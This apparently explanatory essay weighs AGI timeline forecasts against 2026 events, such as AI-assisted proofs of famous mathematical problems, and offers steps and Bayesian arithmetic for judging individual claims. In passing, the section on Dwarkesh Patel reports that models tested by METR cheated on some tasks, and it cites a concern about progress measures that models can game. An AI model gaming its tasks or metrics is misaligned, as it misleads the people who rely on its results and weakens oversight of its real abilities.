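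Brooks retired the original tables in mid-2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explains that few of the dates were still to come and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He will keep reviewing the same three technologies, along with five new predictions for the ten years to 2036, on topics including humanoid robots and language models. He calls the new predictions "directional", and they will be harder to score. One is that only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that the key measure will be how often people have to intervene. Readers in 2036 could disagree about whether that came true, which was rarely possible with the dated predictions. Neither Brooks's record nor Marcus's bet has yet produced a result about AGI.

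### From test scores to AGI

The tournament's organisers found no connection between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their long-run forecasts, though they had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-run judgements to trust. They split the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Those estimates concerned catastrophes, not the date of AGI, so accuracy could still be connected with AGI timelines, but nobody has shown that it is.

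The tournament's one question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the record should change a forecast. A reader who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have averaged their forecasts to get 5%. If skill at forecasting AI benchmarks carries over fully to AGI, the odds of between 2.8 and 65 to 1 in the experts' favour raise that to between 7% and 9%. If the skill doesn't carry over at all, the estimate stays at 5%.

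The record undermines a 1% forecast for AGI by 2030 that relies on the authority of superforecasters, who did badly when they gave low probabilities to advances in AI. But it can't justify a high forecast, because even the experts who did better gave only 9%. A 30% forecast now needs other evidence, such as the trends in AI research since 2022.

Some kinds of scepticism are largely consistent with the record so far. People who think AI will change the economy slowly have been right about output and employment, though the growth in revenue is some evidence against their view. The record is also little evidence against someone who expected test scores to rise sharply but thinks AGI needs something the tests don't measure. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.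 Epoch AI warns that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't mean that AI can automate research.

Sceptics who argued instead that AI was about to stop improving made a prediction about tests, and it failed.

The tournament's question about Bostrom will be settled by the end of 2030. If he affirms by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

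## Mathematics as a test of confident negative predictions

Forecasts of AGI will take years to settle, but some confident predictions about what AI would *not* do in mathematics have already failed. Most researchers expected AI to need decades to solve famous open problems, but it solved several in 2026. It is harder to judge how much these results bear on AGI, because mathematics differs from most other work in ways some sceptics had pointed out beforehand.

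### What people expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven especially difficult problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. Forecasters have since used them to measure progress in AI.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem of this rank in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
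| Benjamin Todd | 7% chance that AI does so by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, just before the proof | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | November 2026 |

The first two forecasts come from Todd and the others from Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

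The surveyed researchers' median of 2054 was too late, but it is compatible with some chance of success in 2026. Todd's 7% was a more definite mistake, though events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. He gave the outcome about a seventh of the probability that a forecast of 50% would have, but seven times as much as a forecast of 1%.

Gary Marcus was more dismissive. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, but the phrase implies a very low one.

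Todd's explanation of his error is useful because many sceptics reasoned the same way. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers someone already knows, as in the FrontierMath benchmark, and having a new insight. The worry was sensible, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

Mathematicians were surprised too. In August, just after OpenAI announced a result in Ramsey theory, Timothy Gowers wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime (Gowers 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). Even Claude was too confident. Mowshowitz shows it giving a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

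### What happened in 2026

In May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and in September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its system took 88 hours to produce the solution, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

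On 6 October OpenAI published 372 more results, which an unreleased model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. One result came close to the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

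A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *n* differs by at most roughly √*n* from the number expected if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

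Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. They confirmed four things:

- The formal statement, which was already in the public library Mathlib, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
- The code proves exactly that statement and not an altered version of it.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

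Some people still refused to believe it, and many of them spread a supposed debunking, as Singal (2026) describes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*.

AI companies could give a misleading picture of their successes by reporting only the problems that suited their models. This is less of a concern with the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out long before AI could solve it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

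### "A gifted human guided the work"

Marcus responded to the Riemann proof within two days. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months.

Alpöge's own account partly supports this. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the right analogy, after which it "far outpaced" him. Outsiders can't divide the credit more exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released the full logs.

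But human guidance can't explain the October results. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, writes that other AI agents produced serious proofs with no human input in the days after the Riemann proof.

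Marcus's objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Riemann proof shows that AGI has arrived, because a system that needs an expert to steer it isn't doing all of the expert's cognitive work. But the objection fails as a defence of the "pure fantasy" claim, because AI solved hundreds of open problems without an expert steering it.

### "Nobody understands the proof"

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the proof for a different reason. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they point out that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share those ideas and build on them, and could in principle check the argument themselves instead of trusting somebody else. Nobody can check 17 million lines of code that way, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026)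 in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

This does change the standard, and De Toffoli and Duede are fairly open about it. They accept that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the ideal, but suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal.

But the underlying worry is older than the Riemann proof. In August, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a professor in Geneva, asked in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) whether mathematics really needs a rapid proliferation of AI-generated proofs. He wasn't making excuses for a failed forecast, since in the same essay he called AI's progress in mathematics spectacular and said the best models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. His view of what mathematics is for is compatible with expecting AGI next year.

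The objection also applies much better to the Riemann proof than to the other results. OpenAI released its October results as written papers, and mathematicians soon found ideas in them. Proofs and Prompts records that Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called both solutions "deeply creative". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to take years to work out the ideas in the Riemann proof (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). If AI could not help with that work, it would lack an important part of a mathematician's ability, which would count against calling it AGI.

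### "Mathematics is a special case"

Marcus's best argument is that mathematicians can check answers automatically. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people formalised over many years. Marcus doubts that either would be much use in biology, business or robotics, and says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

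He deserves credit for that, since he said it before the results and it has held up. METR found in November that models are still weaker at judgement than at tasks a program can score. But his prediction was only a comparison, so it would have been just as correct if AI had solved nothing harder than homework problems in 2026, as long as it did even worse elsewhere. And if he thought AI would do best at mathematics, he had less reason to dismiss Schmidt's forecast.

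*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) argued that language models don't truly understand multiplication, however much data they train on. This earlier claim is harder to score, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle what a model understands. But if the model does lack "true understanding" in Marcus's sense, the proof shows that a system can do mathematics without it that had defeated people for over 150 years.

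Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess. The comparison seems wrong, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. His response to OpenAI's October release was more careful. He wrote that the new system might be a real step towards AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods for anyone to tell (Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*).

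According to Leech and colleagues, only 21% of OpenAI's October results in mathematics were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. These results don't support the view, held by some people, that AI's success is narrow even within mathematics and that it mostly finds counterexamples.

Gowers had a better reason for thinking that people were still ahead in some ways. He argued in August that if AI were better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, its speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results", though he warned that his essay might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August. Eight weeks later OpenAI published 372 results. This doesn't prove that AI is now better at every aspect of mathematics, but it makes his argument much weaker.

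### Why checking matters so much

OpenAI reports that its model fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%, a remarkable result for problems this hard. Because Lean checks the proofs automatically, the failures waste only computing time. Without a reliable check, someone would have to find the few correct answers among many wrong ones.

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability *p*, and a check accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

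*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Accepted answers that are right, if the model is right 6% of the time | The same, if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 91% |
| 50% | 11% | 67% |

Lean is close to the first row. Peer review of a business plan or a theory of depression is probably much closer to the last. A model that transforms mathematics with a 6% success rate could therefore be nearly useless in a field where half of all wrong answers look convincing. But the last column shows that a better model depends much less on the check, so the lack of a tool like Lean in biology may slow AI's progress in that field without stopping it.

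Even in mathematics, Lean checks only part of the work. It confirms that a proof matches a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. Experts had done this for the Riemann hypothesis years before, but nobody had yet done it for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. Torres describes a paper that found a similar problem with Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one, so checking the Lean proof doesn't verify the written argument. Outside mathematics, the hardest part is often stating exactly what would count as success. For example, nobody can list in advance every property of a good school or a fair settlement.

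Experiments add a further difficulty. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, notes that Claude could try any number of approaches to the Riemann hypothesis and discard whatever Lean rejected. A biologist has to collect data to find out whether an idea is wrong, and can never be completely sure of the data. A missing proof also almost never holds up work in biology. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly, because a large part of physics is getting the mathematics right.

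Marcus's point about Mathlib is somewhat weaker now that AI can build such libraries. In May Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but these versions were full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. But this ability helps only where existing knowledge is exact enough to formalise, so it does little for business or medicine.

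### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

If AI's success in mathematics soon carries over to another field, AI research is a likely candidate. Dwarkesh Patel made this case on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

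Patel cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and the company's own estimate that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He says the speed of progress in mathematics was also a very important reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that had occupied leading mathematicians for decades.

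The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. He thinks the limitation matters even less in AI research, because AI companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. A long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians, who want to understand, but trying thousands of ideas and keeping the best would be enormously valuable to an AI company.

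One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty is in defining a good measure of progress that a model can't cheat. In his reply, Patel lists several measures he thinks would work, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that AI improvements made for one kind of task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, but both proved useful for much else.

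Patel is probably right that AI research is closer to mathematics than biology is, but it is still much further from mathematics than he suggests. One independent program checked the entire Riemann proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and its result was final. A new training method, by contrast, may work in a small, cheap experiment and then fail in a large one that costs millions of dollars. The models METR tested also cheated on some tasks, which was Wu's worry.

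The step from better AI research to AI that is good at everything is less certain. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't edit his videos. So methods that worked extremely well in mathematics have only partly carried over to other tasks so far. He expects automated research to close the gap by making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, but nobody has yet observed progress that fast.

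How far the mathematical results should move someone's forecast therefore depends on how much they expect the success to carry over beyond mathematics. Suppose someone gave AGI a 20% chance within ten years at the start of 2026. If they think results like these were twice as likely in a world where AGI is near, their estimate should rise to 33%. If they agree with Marcus that mathematics is a special case, and think the results were only 1.2 times as likely, it should rise to 23%. To justify near-certainty, the results would have to be many times more likely in a world where AGI is near. Gamblers may have raised their estimates too far on another famous problem, P versus NP. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the betting market's probability of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low.

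## How to judge a single claim about timelines

Most people meet this debate one statement at a time. A chief executive promises AGI by 2027, or a professor calls it a century away. Six steps are enough to judge most such statements:

1. Find out what the speaker means by AGI, and by what date it is supposed to arrive or not arrive.
2. Turn the words into a probability.
3. Remove the tone and see what argument is left.
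4. Ask what the speaker expected AI to be unable to do by now, or to have done by now.
5. Ask what would change the speaker's mind.
6. Discount for motive, but don't treat the motive as evidence for the opposite view.

### Turning words into a probability

"Unlikely" can mean a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that most of the 76% in AAAI's survey who doubted that scaling would yield AGI could still have given it a 10% chance or more. If 76% of researchers said 10% and the rest said 60%, the average estimate would be 22%.

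A named year is just as ambiguous. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord remarks that academics may hope listeners will take a year as a median, but most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened. He gives Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time as an example. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

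Some people mention an early date for AGI without predicting that it will arrive by then. Ord notes that people who worry about AI often talk about the next few years because AGI would matter so much if it came then, while more cautious people talk about ten or twenty years because that is more probable. Both groups can assign the same probabilities to the same dates. Asking "do you think that's more likely than not?" usually shows whether someone is making a forecast.

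Removing the tone from a claim can leave very little. "Only a fool could expect glorified autocomplete to do a lawyer's job by 2035" becomes a prediction with a date but no reason for it. "Anyone who has seen our internal models knows what's coming" becomes only a claim to have private evidence. In both cases the listener has to rely on the speaker's judgement, so the speaker's motive and track record matter much more than they would if there were an argument to check.

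### The least impressive feat

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI.

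One panellist said a robot wouldn't be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". AI was then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident it wouldn't reach 80% to 90%. Within a few months a new system had reached about 70%. The prediction still held, but by a smaller margin than the panellist had probably expected.

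The question is about the *least* impressive feat because impressive ones are too easy to name. Anyone can say that AI won't cure every disease by 2028. To name the least impressive one, the speaker has to decide where the limit of AI's abilities will be, which requires some idea of how quickly AI is improving. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows enough to rule things out ten years ahead should find it easy to rule out much weaker things two years ahead. He took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence didn't come from any model of future progress.

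He also thinks such confidence arises because researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. That work always feels hard, because experts move on from problems that have become easy. By his rough estimate, a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012. Even a field's leading researcher can be misled in this way. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

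The test is less decisive than Yudkowsky suggests, because someone can be confident that AGI won't arrive without being confident that any particular feat won't happen. Suppose AGI needs twenty separate abilities, and each has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all twenty is about 1% (0.8²⁰). But AI abilities tend to improve together, because a better model improves many at once. If all twenty depended on the same advance, the chance would be 80%. So a sceptic who can't name a feat should at least be able to say why the missing abilities won't arrive together.

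Believers, in turn, should name the most impressive thing they are confident AI *will* do within two years. Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks have done better than most people on either side by publishing lists of specific tasks with dates.

### The habit of saying no

Experts can build a good reputation by always predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a heuristic that almost always works. In one of his parables, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen asks her advisers every year whether it will. Some of them study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" carved on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes people who are confident and right, so after five hundred years all the advisers consult the rock, and none of them gives a warning when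 the volcano finally erupts.

Some invented figures show why accuracy is the wrong measure here. The rock is right in 99.9% of years, but its message is always the same, so it never gives anyone a reason to change their mind. An adviser who detects nine in ten eruptions but raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet years is right in only 98% of years. When that adviser sounds the alarm, though, the chance of an eruption rises from 0.1% to about 4%, which may be enough to justify moving people off the island.

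Alexander adds that the rock makes people too confident, because they mistake many experts repeating one rule for many separate pieces of evidence.

Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that a rock is fine if all you want is an answer that is almost always right. It would be good enough for someone deciding whether to cancel a holiday in case AGI arrives next week, but it can't help anyone who wants to know whether the next ten years will differ from the last seventy.

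To tell an expert from someone who doubts every new technology, we can check whether the speaker's predictions ever vary. Marcus predicted that tools for checking answers would help AI more in mathematics than in other fields, which blanket doubt could not have led him to predict. It is a bad sign if someone has dismissed cryptocurrency, flying cars, chess computers and language models in the same words.

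### The price of extreme confidence

Suppose one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within seven years and another gives it a lower chance. Once we know the outcome, we can compare their forecasts by dividing the probability one person gave that outcome by the probability the other gave it.

| Second person's forecast | Result against the 10% forecaster if AGI doesn't arrive | Result if it does |
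|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gains a factor of 1.06 | Loses a factor of 2 |
| 1% | Gains a factor of 1.10 | Loses a factor of 10 |
| 0.1% | Gains a factor of 1.11 | Loses a factor of 100 |
| 0.02% | Gains a factor of 1.11 | Loses a factor of 500 |

A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 10% multiplies their score by 0.999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, if the event doesn't happen, and divides it by 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100, if it does. These factors multiply over many similar questions, so it takes about 44 successes to make up for one failure. 0.1% is therefore a better forecast than 10% only if such events happen less than about once in 45 times. Going from 1% to 0.1% gains almost nothing and multiplies the possible loss by ten.

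This isn't an argument against ever saying 0.1%. It is a sensible probability for a particular house burning down this year, because insurers have records of millions of houses. A forecast about AGI rests on an argument instead, and arguments can be wrong. If the argument is sound with probability *c*, and AGI has probability *p* if it is sound and *q* if it isn't, the overall probability is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

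Suppose an argument, if sound, would show that AGI is impossible. Someone who would otherwise give AGI a 10% chance must be 99% sure the argument is sound to lower that estimate to 0.1%. Very few arguments about the future of a technology justify that much confidence.

### Example one: less than 0.1% by 2032

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Later that month, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000.

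The first two steps are easy because the claim already has a date and a number. The definition is more demanding, because Bouchard thinks general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data. A system that did nearly all cognitive work after extremely inefficient training might therefore not count. Bouchard doubts that such a system could exist, since real jobs keep changing, but the definition still lowers the number a little.

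Without the tone, five reasons remain:

- Developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning. By Ord's calculation, one more large improvement by this route would take a million times the computing used for xAI's Grok 4 and five years of the world's electricity.
- AI can't learn from video as it learns from text.
- Many skills, such as psychotherapy, have left too few records to train on.
- AI learns too slowly to adapt. The program AlphaStar practised the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years, over 2,500 times as long as a professional player at most.
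- Language models generalise so badly that they had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

These are proper arguments, and some may well be right, but they don't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. The first rules out one route to better AI, and the superforecaster David Mathers replied that much recent progress had come from better algorithms. On the second, Bouchard says that "we have no idea when it will be solved", which is a reason for uncertainty rather than near-certainty. Even if today's methods can't reach AGI, a 5% chance of finding a better method soon and a 5% chance of then developing it by 2032 multiply to 0.25%, more than twice Bouchard's limit.

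The fourth step weakens Bouchard's argument the most. AI's results in mathematics refuted the claim about novel ideas within a year. Bouchard had doubted that even a million times more data and computing would be enough for AI to produce a first new idea in fields such as physics or biology. Bouchard also called nearly all benchmarks meaningless as measures of progress towards AGI, except possibly the ARC-AGI tests. GPT-6 Astra has since scored almost perfectly on the newest of these.

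One of the reasons behind the 0.1% estimate has failed, so it is better to work out a new estimate from the reasons that remain than to update from 0.1%. An estimate that low stays low even after strong evidence. Even if these results were ten times as likely with AGI near as with AGI far off, 0.1% would rise only to 1%.

Bouchard's exchange with Mathers helps show what would change Bouchard's mind. Mathers said that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard put it below 1 in 10,000, less likely than the discovery that John F. Kennedy is still alive. After finding the survey, Bouchard objected that the 23% was a forecast of what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match in 2030, which isn't the same as its probability. This was a good objection to the 23%, but it doesn't support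 1 in 10,000. Mathers, who is sceptical of the scenario and thinks AGI is probably about 25 years away, still gave it perhaps 2% to 3%.

The last step hardly matters here because readers can check the five reasons for themselves, even though Bouchard is openly scornful of how believers in near-term AGI reason. A reasonable case remains for doubting that scaling alone will produce AGI, but Bouchard's number is far too low for that case to support.

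### Example two: "most likely" in 2026 or 2027

In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it was possible by then and "almost certainly no later than 2030", as Ord's article for Forethought records.

He describes something at least as demanding as AGI, but the probability he gives it is less clear. "Most likely" could mean over 50%, or only that no other two-year period was more likely, and "possibly" is even weaker. Suppose he meant 50% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2030. If he spread the first 50% evenly over two years, a 2026 without such an AI would cut his chance for 2027 to 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75), which is below even odds, unless new evidence had raised it.

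Amodei argues that AI systems that are good at coding and research will help build better ones, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has begun. The AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds that AI will match the best experts before 2028. So Amodei's date isn't absurd, but for it to hold, AI's success at tasks a program can check would have to carry over to nearly everything else within about a year.

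The fourth step counts against him, since he has already missed his deadline for AI-written code.

"Almost certainly" by 2030 is the weaker part of the claim. Suppose three things have to go right: AI keeps speeding up AI research, the gains carry over to other work, and no war, chip shortage or deliberate pause interferes. At 90% each, the chance of all three is 73%. To reach 95%, Amodei would have to be more than 98% sure of each. Compared with someone who says 60%, a forecaster who says 95% assigns 1.6 times as much probability to the actual outcome if the claim is right, and one-eighth as much if it is wrong. Bouchard risks a larger penalty for being wrong, because 99.9% is more extreme than 95%.

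His claim would be easier to judge if he said what he would count as a sign that 2030 is too early. One such sign could be a model that does most of a laboratory's research but improves only slightly at law or management. Because he has a stake in Anthropic, his confidence adds little to the published evidence, but that stake doesn't make a later date more likely.

### Wide distributions

Ord thinks nearly everyone should respond to claims about timelines with a wide distribution of dates. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume many of them are badly wrong. Most of these people also have wide distributions themselves, even those known for a single year. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and is doubling the pace of science. His 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred.

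One objection to giving a very wide range of dates is that it is a way to avoid thinking. The claim that AGI "could be next year or it could be next century" will almost certainly turn out to be true, but someone could make it without considering any evidence. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when the invention was a day away and when it was decades away. They were right to be uncertain, but their forecasts couldn't have warned anyone that an invention was close.

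Ord accepts part of this. He compares an official who hears that the dates are uncertain and picks a favourite date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says one common mistake is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

A wide distribution is also more informative than it seems. Ord's implies about a one in five chance within five years, which contradicts a confident sceptic as directly as it contradicts Amodei. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point with a twenty-sided die. If you roll it until a 1 comes up, you should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. So someone can say "about twenty years away" every year without making a mistake, but if the chance is 5% a year, the chance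 within ten years is 40%.

We can tell whether someone has thought about a wide distribution by asking what makes it wide and when it last changed. A good answer might be that half the uncertainty is about whether AI can acquire research judgement, and that METR's November results moved the median by two years. If neither METR's assessment nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved the distribution in either direction, the person probably chose it because it was comfortable.

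### What to watch for

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people who expect AGI late reconsider: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that it was about halfway to the second sign in August. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation might only keep progress at its current pace, so the share of research automated matters less than whether models also improve faster.

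| What to watch | Result that favours near-term AGI | Result that favours a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects that take a person a month | AI reliably finishes them by the end of 2027 | AI still fails at most of them in mid-2029 |
| AI's share of AI research | It passes half, and models improve faster | It passes half, and models improve no faster than before |
| Research judgement | METR finds AI's designs for new tests useful | The designs are still useless after several new models |
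| Work that a program can't score | New models improve at it about as fast as at coding | Improvement stays mostly in mathematics and code |
| Learning on the job | An agent gets steadily better over months in one post | It still needs its developer to retrain it |

Other events will get more attention than they deserve. Bouchard expects the valuations of AI companies to crash and thinks believers should count a crash as evidence against near-term AGI. But investors can overpay for a technology that is improving quickly. If a crash has a 60% chance when AGI is near and 75% when it isn't, it should lower a 20% estimate that AGI is near only to 17%. The end of 2027 won't settle much either. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the evidence will favour someone who gave it a 5% chance over someone who gave it 50% by a factor of less than two.

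Yudkowsky doubts that any sign short of AGI itself will convince everyone. The feats AI achieves first tend to be those that were easier than they looked, as with chess, so sceptics can always say afterwards that a feat was easy, and they will sometimes be right. Both sides can guard against this by writing down beforehand how likely they think each result is. Suppose they agree that if AGI is less than ten years away, there is a 90% chance that METR will find AI's test designs useful by the end of 2028, and that otherwise the chance is 30%. If METR does find them useful, a sceptic who gave AGI within ten years a 5% chance should raise that to 14%. If it doesn't, a believer who gave it a 50% chance should lower that to about 13%.
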